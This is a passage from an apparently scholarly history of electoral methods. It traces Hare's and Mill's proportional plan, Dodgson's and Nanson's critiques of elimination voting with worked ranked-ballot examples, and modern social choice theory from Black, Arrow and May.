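Mill also considered the reply that local injustices balance out because a party that loses in one place wins in another. He thought this was roughly true in 1861. He argued that it would stop being true if nearly everyone had the vote, because manual workers would then be the majority in every district and no other class could elect anyone.

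The plan would also change the relation between members and voters. In the chapter *Of True and False Democracy*, Mill wrote that every member would represent "a unanimous constituency". All of a member's voters would have chosen him from the whole country, either because he best expressed their opinions or because they trusted him to think for them. Some of them might still have preferred another candidate. In the 30-voter example, four of the ten ballots that elected Q had P first. The further down voters' lists officials had to go, the weaker the personal tie would become.

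Mill agreed with Condorcet that some political opinions are better than others, but Condorcet hoped that counting votes would reveal the better answer. Mill expected educated members to be outvoted regularly, but he thought the majority would have to answer their arguments and would sometimes be persuaded. This would show, he wrote, whether the winning opinion "would also prevail if the votes were weighed as well as counted". A legislature that excludes minorities never hears those arguments, however accurately each district picks its winner.

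### Party managers

After the *Considerations* appeared, critics objected that the plan would strengthen parties and cliques, because each party could circulate a list of 658 names for loyal voters to copy out. In a reply added to a later edition, Mill conceded that organised groups would always have an advantage over scattered individuals. But he said that those individuals had no influence at all under the existing system, so whatever they gained would be an improvement. He argued that no party could win more than its share of seats, and that a small group would get its share and "not a particle more".

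Mill admitted one real difficulty. Voters who wanted independent members might know of only a few and fill the rest of the ballot with party names. Their ballots could then help party candidates against other independents they would have preferred. He suggested limiting each voter to twenty or fifty names if this became a problem, since no voter has a real opinion about 658 candidates.

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, made a more searching criticism in *The English Constitution*. He granted much of Hare's case. He was a Liberal with a vote in a county that had returned two Tories for twenty years, and he expected it to do so for the rest of his life. But he thought that letting voters form their own constituencies would ruin Parliament.

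For simplicity, Bagehot imagined 658,000 voters dividing themselves into groups, with the 658 largest groups each electing a member. A perfectly even division would put 1,000 voters in each. A voter would waste his vote by joining a group that was too small or already big enough, and only a central party office would know which groups needed more voters. Bagehot imagined a Liberal writing to this office and being told that "Mr. Gladstone, sir, is full", along with the names of three acceptable candidates who still needed votes. The office would choose candidates for their obedience, and members would be tied to their party more tightly than ever.

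Mill's reply to earlier critics also counts against this part of Bagehot's argument, although he did not address it to Bagehot. Mill said Americans voted for the party ticket because a vote for anyone who could not win a majority was thrown away. Under Hare's plan, a vote for an independent of known worth had almost as good a chance of electing someone as a vote for a party man. Bagehot's office gets its power from the fear of wasting a vote, and the transferable ballot largely removes that fear. If Gladstone already has enough votes, the ballot goes to the next name, and the voter need not write to anybody. Bagehot knew he had left out transfers, which answer this particular objection, but he thought it useless to "pile detail on detail" when the principle was wrong.

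Transferring votes does not answer Bagehot's other objection. He argued that a geographical district contains people of many opinions, none held very strongly, which leaves its member free to use his judgment. A group of voters united by a shared belief would watch its member closely, make him "the messenger of its mandates, and the delegate of its determinations", and demand frequent elections so that it could replace him. Chapels outside the Church of England would combine to elect their own members, such as one for the Baptists of Tavistock, Totnes and other towns. Bagehot believed that parliamentary government needs a majority of moderate, independent men, and he expected Hare's plan to produce zealots and party servants.

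Mill and Bagehot described the same close tie between a member and like-minded voters. Mill believed it would rest on trust. He told the Commons that electors would choose the person to whom they were most willing to leave questions on which they had not yet formed an opinion. A reader of Mill's books might vote for Mill on that basis, but the account is less convincing for a single-issue society, and Mill offered no mechanism to stop such a society from instructing its member.

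### The Commons in 1867

Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the official report of debates, records the Reform Bill in committee on 30 May 1867. The bill would give many more people the vote, and Mill moved an amendment to add Hare's plan to it.

Mill argued that the plan followed from the principles of both parties. Conservatives feared that manual workers would swamp every other class, but under the plan no sizeable minority could be swamped. Democrats believed in equal representation, but under the existing system nearly half the voters had members chosen for them by the other half. He told those who found the plan too complicated that sorting letters at the Post Office would also sound complicated if anyone wrote the process down.

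The amendment kept some local representation, since each constituency's member would be whichever of the 658 winners had the most votes there. It was also simpler than the plan in Mill's book. A ballot passed to the next candidate named on it only when those named earlier already had their quotas, and any remaining seats went to the candidates with the next highest totals, much as in Denmark.

Mill said he would settle for a trial in which only voters who chose to join a national register used the new system. Hare had suggested something similar two years earlier. The Spectator explained in 1865 that if 100,000 of the 1,316,000 registered voters joined such a register, they would elect fifty members. The Spectator reported that members of the House "slightly discussed" Mill's proposal, and a speaker in a later debate, recorded in Hansard, said that Mill withdrew it.

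### Did Hare and Mill have a single office in mind?

Morton invokes Hare and Mill to defend instant-runoff voting. He writes that the method's implicit aim, "as Thomas Hare and John Stuart Mill themselves explained", is to balance voters' comparisons between the candidates with a mandate from those who rank the winner high. He quotes neither man on this, and their own words support only part of it.

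Hare and Mill certainly held that a winner needs enough willing supporters, which is the point of the quota and of Mill's unanimous constituency. They also gave some importance to a high place on the ballot. Mill wanted officials to fill quotas with "first votes being preferred to second, second to third", and Hare's calculation of 1857 gave higher places more weight. Reformers had used the word "mandate" before them. Hoag and Hallett quote the French mathematician Gergonne, who proposed in 1820 that anyone with "a mandate from two hundred voters" should become a deputy.

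The other half of Morton's balance is harder to find. Voters compare candidates when they rank them, but nothing in Hare's or Mill's count determines which of two candidates most voters prefer. Hare did write of "comparative majorities" but never defined the phrase. Marostica infers that it meant having more votes than the other candidates who fell short of a quota.

More importantly, these writings are about filling a legislature. Hare's clauses deal with the House of Commons. Mill's chapter comes closest to a single office in a passage on American presidential elections. He complained that the strongest party never dared to nominate its strongest men, because each had offended some section of it, and instead chose "a man without any distinctive peculiarity" to whom nobody would strongly object. Such a candidate survives because each section of the party has a veto, which is different from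 beating every rival in a majority vote, so the passage is not a direct argument against electing a compromise candidate like C in the 100-voter election. Mill did not say how Americans should elect a president.

His amendment of 1867 included a rule for filling one seat. If a member died or took office, the voters whose ballots had elected him, or a majority of them, would choose a successor. The clause contains no mention of rankings or elimination. Andræ's rules were more explicit. When only one member was to be elected, they set the whole system aside and gave the seat to the candidate with the most votes.

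Hare's quota does not suit a single seat either, because it divides the votes by the number of seats, so a candidate would need every vote. Hoag and Hallett trace the smaller quota, which requires just over half the votes for one seat, to another London barrister, H. R. Droop, in 1868. With Droop's quota, the one-seat case becomes instant-runoff voting, and reformers began to use Hare's ballot this way from 1871. Morton's account of the method's purpose therefore belongs to that later history. It extends something Hare and Mill said about members of a large assembly to single-seat elections, which these writings do not discuss.

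Extending the method to a single office needs its own argument, because filling one office is more like a vote in the assembly than an election to it. Everybody gets the same president or mayor, including those who voted for someone else. Mill said that the minority must give way in decisions of that kind, but he did not say how to identify the majority when there are three options. Hare's reason for leaving some preferences unread also no longer applies. In the 30-voter example, officials could ignore what P's supporters thought of R and S because those voters already had a member. In the 100-voter election, officials never look at the second preferences of B's 35 supporters, all of whom prefer C to A, even though B loses and those voters elect nobody.

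## Hare's ballot applied to a single seat, 1871–1926

William Robert Ware, who taught architecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began following the British debate about Hare's plan around 1870. According to *Instant Runoff*, he knew it would be very hard to stop Americans electing Congress by district, and the United States gives considerable power to single officials such as mayors and governors. He realised that Hare's transferable ballot could also fill single posts like these, a step Hare and Mill had not taken.

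Ware mentioned the idea in 1871 while describing a trial of Hare's system, according to *History and use of instant-runoff voting*. His account, whose title appears in Electowiki's *Instant-runoff voting*, concerned the nomination of overseers for Harvard College. Ware never campaigned for the method, but he seems to have lobbied for it at MIT, which adopted it for its elections.

Under Hare's plan, a transfer improves the voter's chance of being represented by a member they voted for. When there is only one seat to fill, transfers instead build a majority for one candidate. Over the next decade, the mathematicians Charles Dodgson in Oxford and Edward Nanson in Melbourne examined this kind of count, and both concluded that it could elect the wrong candidate.

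### Dodgson's three pamphlets

Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, taught mathematics at Christ Church, an Oxford college whose governing body made appointments. He wrote *A Discussion of the Various Methods of Elections* (1873) in under a week. It criticises six methods, including one that repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest votes, the same count as Ware's.

Dodgson's example has eleven voters and four candidates. B, C and D have three first preferences each, and all nine of these voters put A second. The other two voters put A first. A is therefore eliminated first, and C eventually wins. Dodgson thought A plainly should have won, because nobody ranked A lower than second. A would also have beaten each of the others by 8 to 3, but he did not yet make that argument.

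Dodgson's remedy in 1873 was to award marks as in the Borda count, although he wrote that he could not say whether the method was new. He was willing to follow it even against an outright majority. In another of his examples, six of the eleven voters ranked B first and A second, while the other five ranked A first and B last. A received 27 marks to B's 18, and Dodgson had no doubt that A should win.

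The college seems to have tried the marks the same day to choose a reader. Green-Armytage reports in an online appendix to *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* that two candidates had close totals, so the members voted between them and chose the one with slightly fewer marks.

Six months later, in *Suggestions As to the Best Method of Taking Votes* (1874), Dodgson no longer recommended starting with marks. He proposed that if no option had an outright majority, the meeting should vote on the options two at a time until one had beaten every other. *A Method of Taking Votes* (1876) kept this aim but replaced most of the separate votes with ranked lists. Dodgson had moved from Borda's position to Condorcet's, possibly without having heard of either man.

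Dodgson gave a legal reason as well as a mathematical one. The college's ordinance awarded the post to the candidate with "the greatest number of votes". He thought that if A won by elimination but would lose to B in a straight vote, any voter who had not agreed to the procedure could appeal against the result.

The pamphlet of 1876 also contains a more difficult example, with 15 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
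|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | D | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |
| 2 | C | D | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | B | A |
| 2 | D | A | C | B |
| 1 | D | B | C | A |

Nobody is a Condorcet winner here, but D comes very close. D beats both A and B by 11 to 4 and loses to C by 8 to 7, so D would beat everybody if one voter who ranks C above D swapped the two. Successive elimination removes D first, because D has three first preferences and the others have four each. It removes C next, and A then beats B by 8 to 7, although A loses head-to-head to both D and C, the latter by 9 to 6.

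People had told Dodgson that his examples were extreme cases that could never happen. He observed that they always said so instantly, without looking at the details.

When the majorities formed a cycle, he wanted the chairman to tell the meeting how many changes of vote each option would need to beat all the others. The members could then debate further and revise their lists. If the cycle persisted, he thought there should be no election. A college can leave a post empty for a while, but this is less practical for a seat in parliament.

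Dodgson also explained how to create a cycle on purpose. He advised voters who wanted neither of the two options being voted on to vote against the more popular one. If that option loses even once, it no longer beats every other, and the voters' own favourite has another chance. He published the trick because he wanted elections to follow the majority's wishes rather than the skill of a few tactical voters, and he thought it fairer for everyone to know it.

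### Nanson's twelve electors

In October 1882 Edward Nanson, professor of mathematics at the University of Melbourne, read the Royal Society of Victoria his paper *Methods of Election* (Nanson, 1882), on filling a single post. What he called the fundamental condition was that a method must not be able to produce a result contrary to the wishes of the majority. He claimed that no method in use met it.

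Nanson began with twelve electors and three candidates, who have five, four and three first preferences. He then supposed that the supporters of B and C both like A least, and that A's supporters prefer C to B:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality, although B and C would each beat A head to head by 7 to 5. In Nanson's view, A wins only because two better candidates are standing against him.

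A runoff between the top two corrects this mistake but eliminates C, the Condorcet winner. C's three supporters turn to B, who beats A by 7 to 5. But the electors prefer C to A by 7 to 5 and C to B by 8 to 4. Ware's method gives the same result here.

In *Methods of the Second Class*, the part of the paper on runoffs, Nanson argued that A should be eliminated, since the majority considers A worse than both of the others. All twelve electors would then have a right to decide between B and C, and they would choose C. In the runoff they decide between A and B instead, because it eliminates by first preferences.

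Nanson also doubted the worth of the final majority in a runoff. Some second-round voters have only "a choice of evils", he wrote, and the candidate they vote for may not represent them in any sense. This is a good reason to be careful about treating B's seven votes as a mandate, but it applies equally to C. C's eight votes against B include the five electors who wanted A, and the ballots do not show whether those five liked C or merely disliked B more.

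### Removing candidates who are not above average

Nanson's own method uses Borda's points to decide whom to eliminate. In each round, a candidate earns one point on each ballot for every remaining rival ranked lower. Officials remove everyone whose total is at or below the average, recalculate the points without them, and continue until one candidate remains.

In the twelve-elector case, A has 10 points, B has 11 and C has 15. The average is 12, so A and B are both eliminated and C wins in the first round.

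The Borda count would also have elected C, but Nanson's example against it shows why a second round can matter. In that example, five electors rank the candidates A, B, C; two rank them A, C, B; and five rank them B, C, A. A is the first preference of seven of the twelve electors, yet Borda's method elects B, with 15 points to A's 14 and C's 7. Under Nanson's method, officials eliminate C, the only candidate below the average of 12 points, and A then beats B by 7 to 5.

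The proof that this method never removes a Condorcet winner is short. *Method Proposed* gives it for three candidates, and *Cases of More than Three Candidates* extends it to any number. Suppose that *V* voters have ranked all the candidates and that *n* candidates remain. A candidate's points equal the candidate's votes in all the pairwise contests added together. Each contest shares out *V* votes, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contests, so the candidates have *Vn*(*n* − 1)/2 points between them. Dividing by *n* gives the average:

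*V*(*n* − 1)/2.

A Condorcet winner has more than *V*/2 votes in each of *n* − 1 contests, so their total is more than *V*(*n* − 1)/2, which is the average. Removing other candidates does not change this, because the Condorcet winner still beats everyone who is left. In every round, somebody else must therefore be below the average, so all the others are eventually eliminated.

By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser has fewer than *V*/2 votes in each contest, so it falls below the average and is eliminated in the first round.

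Nanson also proved, more generally, that if every candidate in a group beats every candidate outside it, the winner must come from that group. Two members of the group split *V* votes in the contest between them, an average of *V*/2 each, and each member gets more than *V*/2 against any outsider. The group's average score is therefore higher than the average for all candidates, so at least one member survives each round in which any outsiders remain.

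This matters when there is a majority cycle at the top. Every candidate in the cycle loses to some other, so whoever wins, a majority would have preferred someone else. Dodgson concluded that nobody should win, while Nanson claimed only that the result "cannot be shown to be erroneous", provided that the winner comes from the smallest such group.

With three candidates in a cycle, Nanson's method also agrees with Condorcet's rule of dropping the smallest majority, as long as one majority is smaller than the other two. Suppose A beats B by the smallest margin, B beats C, and C beats A. A's loss to C is larger than its win over B, so A's points are below the average and A is eliminated. B's win over C is larger than its loss to A, so B stays in. C is either eliminated with A or loses to B in the next round, so B wins. In Condorcet's cyclical example with 60 voters, B has 69 points, A has 58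 and C has 53. Only B is above the average of 60, so B wins at once.

### Why Nanson still recommended Ware's method

Nanson showed that Ware's method can reject the best candidate, but he still called it a great improvement on plurality. Suppose pairwise majorities rank the candidates from A, the best, down to Q, the second worst, and R, the worst. Plurality might elect R. Ware's method can never do that, but it might eliminate every candidate better than Q in turn and elect Q.

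Nanson had practical reasons for his opinion of Ware's method. Officials using it read one name on each ballot, and after the first count they handle only the ballots of the candidate they have just eliminated. Nanson's own method requires them to read every position on every ballot. He expected each round to remove about half the candidates, so eight candidates would take about three rounds, but he admitted that the work would be tedious in a large electorate unless there were very few candidates.

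He thought Ware's method extremely suitable for political elections, and in *Wake's Method* he observed that the strongest party is sure to win however many candidates it puts up. This is true if its supporters make up more than half the voters and rank all of its candidates above everyone else's, though the winner may not be the candidate they like best. Nanson was less optimistic about contests between three parties. With three candidates, Ware's method is the same as the top-two runoff, which he considered altogether unsuitable for such contests.

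He also saw a defence against one kind of insincere voting. Under Ware's method, nobody can help a favourite by putting a dangerous rival last, because officials do not read a lower preference until every candidate above it has gone out. (The related guarantee that adding a lower preference cannot hurt a candidate ranked above it now has the name "later-no-harm".) His own method has no such protection. Take an election with 20 voters:

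| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | A | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |

B is the Condorcet winner. Under Nanson's method, B has 28 points, A has 26 and C has 6. The average is 20, so C is eliminated and B beats A by 11 to 9. If A's nine supporters dishonestly put B last, B falls to 19 points and C rises to 15, while A still has 26. Only A is above the average, so A wins. Under Ware's method, the same manoeuvre doesn't change the result. C is eliminated, C's three ballots pass to B, and B wins by 11 to 9 whatever A's supporters wrote below A's name.

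Nanson's proof therefore concerns the rankings voters write down. If some voters misstate their preferences, his method can fail to elect the candidate who would beat each of the others on honest ballots.

Ware's method can reward a different kind of insincere voting. In the twelve-elector case, if A's five supporters vote honestly, B, their last choice, wins. If two of them put C first instead, the count becomes C 5, B 4 and A 3. A is eliminated and C wins, a result all five prefer to B's election. Nanson's remark about rivals at the bottom of the ballot is correct, but voters still cannot always safely put their favourite first.

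### An office or a representative

In *Case of Several Vacancies*, at the end of his paper, Nanson said that one must first decide whether the majority should fill all the vacancies or the winners should represent different sections of the voters.

Nanson gives the example of a board of governors appointing several officers. The board wants only the fittest person for each post, and representation is irrelevant. Nanson would fill one post by his own method, erase the winner's name from the ballots, and use the same ballots to fill the next, so that the majority decides every appointment.

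Electing a legislature is a different task, because the representatives will decide many questions for the voters. As far as possible, every section of the electorate should therefore have some representatives. Nanson looked to Hare and Andræ for a way to achieve this. He later explained proportional representation in *Electoral Reform* (1899) and became one of its leading advocates in Australia. His position was consistent with majority rule, since Mill had also wanted the majority to win decisions in the assembly without choosing every member of it.

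Nanson's one complaint about Hare's system was that it eliminates the candidate with the fewest current votes, which he thought his results showed to be unsatisfactory there too. A candidate who was an acceptable second choice for a great many voters might be eliminated before any of them needed a second choice.

Dodgson similarly came to want majorities to decide college appointments, but Parliament to reflect the proportions of opinion among voters. In 1884 he published a scheme for electing such a Parliament, and he told Lord Salisbury, the Conservative leader, that the scheme had no political bias of its own.

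The barrister H. R. Droop devised the quota that makes instant-runoff voting the one-seat case of Hare's system. In *On Methods of Electing Representatives*, published the year before Nanson's paper, Droop (1881) considered what he called majority voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and may give each candidate only one. He thought it would probably work quite well if voters mainly wanted the most honest, intelligent and competent candidates and each voter judged independently. The voters would sometimes make a mistake but would be "much oftener right than wrong".

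This is close to Condorcet's picture of an election, but Droop objected that it no longer described real ones. He argued that voters paid little attention to personal qualifications and looked mainly at what candidates promised to support. He did not blame them, but he thought this made majority voting work very differently. Once a majority agreed on a programme, it could fill every seat with people who shared it, and smaller groups had to attach themselves to one of two large parties or elect nobody.

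Droop was too generous to majority voting even in the case he thought favourable. He said that a majority would have judged every winner superior to every loser, but an example that Nanson used for another purpose shows that this does not follow. Twelve electors have two votes each and give nine to A, eight to B and seven to C, so A and B win the two seats. The seven who voted for C had to give their second votes to A or B, even if they all thought C better than either. In that case, a majority of the electors prefers C to both winners.

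Nanson's test depends on the job the winners will do, and Droop's on what the voters are trying to achieve. The two tests usually agree for a college appointment or a legislature. Electing a mayor or a president is harder, because voters are fighting over policies but only one person can win. Droop's analysis suggests that counting votes will not reveal who is best in such a contest, and a single office cannot be divided proportionally to give the losing side a share. Nanson would still let the majority decide, but he would have to defend this by the majority's right to have its way, since the voters are no longer giving independent opinions about fitness.

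T. R. Ashworth, a Melbourne politician, and H. P. C. Ashworth, a civil engineer, agreed with Droop that the method of election had produced the two-party system, but considered this its great merit. Ashworth and Ashworth (1901) argued in *Proportional Representation Applied to Party Government* that Hare's system would break voters into groups and destroy party government. They wanted multi-seat districts in which two main parties would each win a fair share of the seats.

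The Ashworths also rejected the idea that a member should speak for one like-minded section, as he would in Mill's unanimous constituency. They wrote that a representative "must be in general favour with all sections". First preferences measure general favour poorly. In the twelve-elector case, C has the fewest first preferences but is the only candidate nobody ranks last. The Ashworths' principle therefore gives some support to considering lower preferences, although they were defending moderate parties and not a pairwise count.

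### How much a second choice should count

Ware's method, like Hare's plan, gives a transferred vote its full value. B's final total of seven in the twelve-elector case consists of four first preferences and three second preferences, which officials count equally. Counting them equally is easy to defend if one thinks of each round as a new vote among the remaining candidates, in which everyone has one vote. But, as in the 100-voter election, officials never read the second preferences for the Condorcet winner.

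American reformers also proposed a counting method called the Bucklin system, partly for party primaries. FairVote, an American group that supports instant-runoff voting, describes a version in which officials look at second choices only if nobody has a majority of first choices. They then add the second choices, at full value, to the totals of the two leading candidates, so a voter who marks two names may have two votes in the final total.

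In the twelve-elector case this again gives B seven votes and A five. If officials add second choices to every candidate's total, as Condorcet proposed in 1793, C wins with twelve. But B's supporters then have a reason to leave the second place blank, since their second choices help C against B. If all four did so, C's lead over B would shrink from 12–7 to 8–7. Ware's method avoids this difficulty by counting a ballot's second choice only after its first choice has been eliminated, but it eliminates C first.

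Australians adopted Ware's solution after trying some variations. Queensland introduced a form in 1893 that eliminated all but the top two candidates at once, according to FairVote's *The History of Instant Runoff Voting*, and Western Australia began eliminating candidates one at a time in 1908. The federal parliament adopted the method for the House of Representatives in 1918, and Australians first used it at a general election in 1919.

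The *Appendices* of Britain's royal commission on electoral systems open with an extract from Nanson's paper, followed by the laws of Queensland and Western Australia. The introduction to Humphreys's *Proportional Representation* (1911) criticizes the commissioners for hesitating to bring proportional representation into the House of Commons even on a small scale, although they saw much to be said for it in an elected second chamber.

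In the United States, the Proportional Representation League accepted Nanson's reason for treating a single office differently from a legislature but preferred Ware's method of filling it. Fain quotes the League's description of the one-seat count as "a good system of majority preferential voting", suitable for choosing a single administrative official but not proportional. Hoag and Hallett, whose 1926 book promoted the multi-seat system, were leading members of the League. Australia's House is a legislature, so by Nanson's reasoning its voters are choosing representatives and should have had a proportional system. Ware's method could stop candidates of the same party from dividing its vote, but it left the losing voters in each district without a member of their own, the problem Hare had complained of in 1857.

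Nanson's method was tried in one American city, Marquette, Michigan, which adopted it in 1918 with the points reversed so that lower totals were better. Gruber (2025), in *Nanson's voting method*, recounts that only three elections over the next 15 years had enough candidates to need it. In the first, in 1920, the unfamiliar format confused voters, and officials threw out at least 100 ballots.

The 1928 election for city commissioner caused more trouble. Simon Anderson and Ralph Eldredge were expected to be the strong candidates and William Janzen the weak one. Eldredge won, and Janzen finished only a few points behind Anderson. Many people believed that Eldredge's and Janzen's supporters had agreed to rank each other's candidate second so that Anderson would be ranked third. Nobody proved it, but the 20-voter election shows that the method can reward this kind of voting. Anderson won in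 1932 and announced that he would move to repeal the system, which was repealed in February 1933. The candidate with the most first choices had won all three contests, so plurality voting would have elected the same people if first choices had been the same.

The Senate of Nanson's own university adopted Ware's method shortly before he read his paper. In 1925 a conference of the university's governing bodies reconsidered the question and decided that university elections should require a majority. Baldwin (1926), in *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election*, reports that the conference thought Nanson's method was the best available but feared that counting the votes would take too much work with more than a few candidates.

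## The social ranking view in modern theory, from 1948

Duncan Black, an economist at Glasgow University, worked out a theory of elections before he knew the work of Borda and Condorcet at first hand. He published it in articles in 1948 and 1949, and in a note to the second he acknowledged that Borda and Condorcet had proposed his test for a winner long before. Soon afterwards the Americans Kenneth Arrow and Kenneth May gave the subject its modern form. Condorcet had regarded a social ranking as an estimate of the candidates' true merits, but the new theorists mostly took voters' preferences as given and asked what a group could reasonably conclude from them.

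### Black's value judgment

Black (1949), in *The Theory of Elections in Single-Member Constituencies*, asked which candidate ought to win a seat if we know only how each voter ranks the candidates. He thought the most reasonable answer was the candidate who "on the whole or on the average, stands highest" in the voters' rankings. He acknowledged that this didn't follow from the rankings themselves, because who ought to win is a moral question and the rankings are only facts. Black wrote that anyone who draws a moral conclusion from such facts has to "jump the unbridgeable chasm" between science and morals, and can do little more than state the assumptions behind the jump.

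Black thought that if each voter had named only one candidate, we would have to conclude that the candidate with the most first preferences deserved to win. Rankings can change the answer because they record each voter's attitude to all the candidates. This is a good reason to consider lower preferences, but it does not show how much they should count.

Black also noted that there is more than one kind of average. In the 100-voter election, C has the best average position on the ballots, 1.75, compared with 2.07 for A and 2.18 for B, and is also the Condorcet winner. But averaging positions always gives the same result as the Borda count, so among Condorcet's 81 voters B comes first, although A is the Condorcet winner. The median, another kind of average, leads to Condorcet's answer when the candidates stand on a line.

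### The median voter

Suppose that the candidates stand in order from left to right, and that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much the voter likes each candidate rises to one peak and then falls. In his median voter theorem, he showed that, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other candidate.

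Here is an example with five voters and four candidates, who stand in the order A, B, C, D:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | B | C | A | D |
| 2 | D | C | B | A |

If we line up the voters by their favourites, we get A, A, B, D, D. The third voter is the median, so B should win every pairwise contest, and it does, by 3 to 2 each time.

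When the median voter's favourite faces any candidate further right, the median voter and everyone to the left of that voter must prefer the median voter's favourite, because the other candidate is further from their own favourites in the same direction. These voters are more than half the electorate, so the median voter's favourite wins. The same argument works in reverse for any candidate further left.

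The theorem also produces a complete social ranking. Grofman recalls in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* that Black showed that single-peaked preferences remain single-peaked when some candidates drop out. If B leaves, the favourites become A, A, C, D, D, so C beats everyone who remains. If C leaves too, A beats D by 3 to 2. The ranking is B, C, A, D, and there can be no majority cycle.

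B comes first in this ranking with only one first preference, and C comes second with none. Instant-runoff voting would eliminate C and then B, whose one ballot would pass to A, and A would beat D by 3 to 2. The theorem identifies the candidate who would win every two-way contest, but few voters may rank that candidate first.

If the five voters know one another's rankings, some may vote strategically to stop A from winning. D's supporters could put C first, and C would then win with the help of B's supporter. A's supporters could respond by putting B first, which would give B an outright majority. Grofman proved that when preferences are single-peaked and everyone votes strategically with full information, elimination from the bottom elects the Condorcet winner. In this example, two of B's three first preferences would come from voters who preferred A, so it would be hard to say how much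 of a mandate B had.

Black's theorem also requires the candidates to lie along a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not extend to elections in which candidates differ on more than one dimension, such as taxes and religion. They found conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64 percent of the vote. This is a weaker guarantee, because 55 or 60 percent of voters may still prefer another candidate.

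### Arrow's question

Black and his predecessors had mostly studied particular voting procedures. Arrow instead started with conditions that a good procedure might have to meet and asked which procedures met them. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he looked for a procedure that would turn any profile into a social ordering, a ranking of the options from best to worst that may include ties.

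The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in their modern form:

- The procedure must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result must always be an ordering and never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the social ordering must agree.
- There must be no dictator, a voter whose preferences the social ordering always follows.
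- The social ordering of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except the second, because it can produce a cycle.

The last condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Condorcet's example of 81 voters can illustrate. Suppose the ten voters who ranked the candidates B, C, A vote B, A, C instead, and the other voters change nothing. A's Borda total rises from 182 to 192 while B's remains 190, so A overtakes B. Independence forbids this reversal because every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before. Condorcet made much the same complaint about Borda's method, and the political scientist Iain McLean finds the first statement of the condition in the *Essai*.

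Arrow illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the voting. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this example does not quite fit his condition, which compares elections that differ in voters' preferences. In the example, the preferences stay the same and the list of candidates gets shorter. Theorists call both ideas "independence". The second, which we can call the dropout condition, requires that a winner still win if some of the losers leave the race.

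The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was treating society as if it were a person. We expect an individual to have consistent preferences, but it is less obvious why a group should. Arrow later gave a more practical reason for requiring an ordering, that the group's choice should not depend on the path it takes. Suppose that majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If a committee votes on X and Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If it begins with Y and Z, X wins in the end, and if it begins with X and Z, Y does. Whichever option enters last wins, so the person who sets the agenda can decide the outcome. This matters even to people who only want to fill an office and don't need a social ranking.

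A version of Arrow's result also applies to rules that select only a winner, so giving up the ranking does not avoid it. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) state this version in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*. Its conditions include the dropout condition and equal treatment of voters and of candidates, and again no rule meets them all for every profile.

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments". Someone who wants to count first preferences as a source of authority can therefore accept the theorem and reject the judgment that only voters' rankings of A and C should matter when choosing between them.

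### From two candidates to many

May's theorem of 1952 shows that majority rule is the only rule for a vote between two options that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that gaining votes never hurts an option and breaks a tie in its favour.

Arrow's independence condition requires each pair of candidates to be ranked using only voters' preferences between those two. If the decision about each pair must also satisfy May's conditions, then the majority must decide every pair. A Condorcet winner has a majority over every rival and therefore ranks first. On these premises, no social ranking in the 100-voter election could put A above C.

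The same premises lead to a contradiction when the majorities form a cycle, since no ranking can agree with all of them. A cycle among the lower candidates does not affect the winner, but one at the top leaves nobody in first place. The Borda count avoids this problem by giving up independence. It ranks the candidates in every profile and treats voters and candidates equally, but it can put a Condorcet winner second.

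Grofman gives a proof that does not mention a ranking. It applies to any rule that uses majority rule when there are two candidates and also satisfies the dropout condition. If such a rule elects S from a longer list, S must still win when every candidate except S and one rival is removed. A majority must therefore prefer S to that rival. The same is true for every rival, so S must be the Condorcet winner.

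This argument is valid, but a mandate theorist can accept majority rule for two candidates and still reject the dropout condition. If B leaves the 100-voter election, C beats A by 60 to 40. Instant-runoff voting elects A when B is present, so it violates the condition. But C's first preferences also rise from 25 to 60 when B leaves. If first preferences help give a winner authority, this increase matters, and C may deserve to win only when B is absent.

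### The moral case for majority rule

May's theorem shows which rule satisfies certain conditions, but it does not establish why the conditions matter. Anonymity and neutrality are attractive because they require a rule to treat all voters equally and all options equally. This is a good reason to use majority rule with two options, but it does not single out a rule for three. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count all treat voters and options equally, apart from how they break ties.

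The rules differ more on positive responsiveness. Under instant-runoff voting, moving a winner up on some ballots can change which rival is eliminated first and cause the winner to lose. Plurality and the Borda count do not have this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by the philosophers Robert Goodin and Christian List that plurality satisfies generalised versions of May's conditions when ballots show only first preferences. This agrees with Black's remark about single votes. So extending May's theorem to more than two candidates need not lead to Condorcet, because the result depends on what the ballots record.

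The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave a different argument for majority rule. If a voter is equally likely to favour either option in a future vote and gains one unit of satisfaction from getting the preferred result, majority rule maximises the voter's expected satisfaction. On a committee of five whose members decide independently, each member is on the winning side if at least two of the other four agree with them, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 69 percent. If one member made all the decisions, each of the others would get their preferred result only half the time.

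Rae and Taylor assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. If some voters care more than others, majority rule may not maximise total satisfaction. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that it would be better to weight each vote in proportion to the voter's stake.

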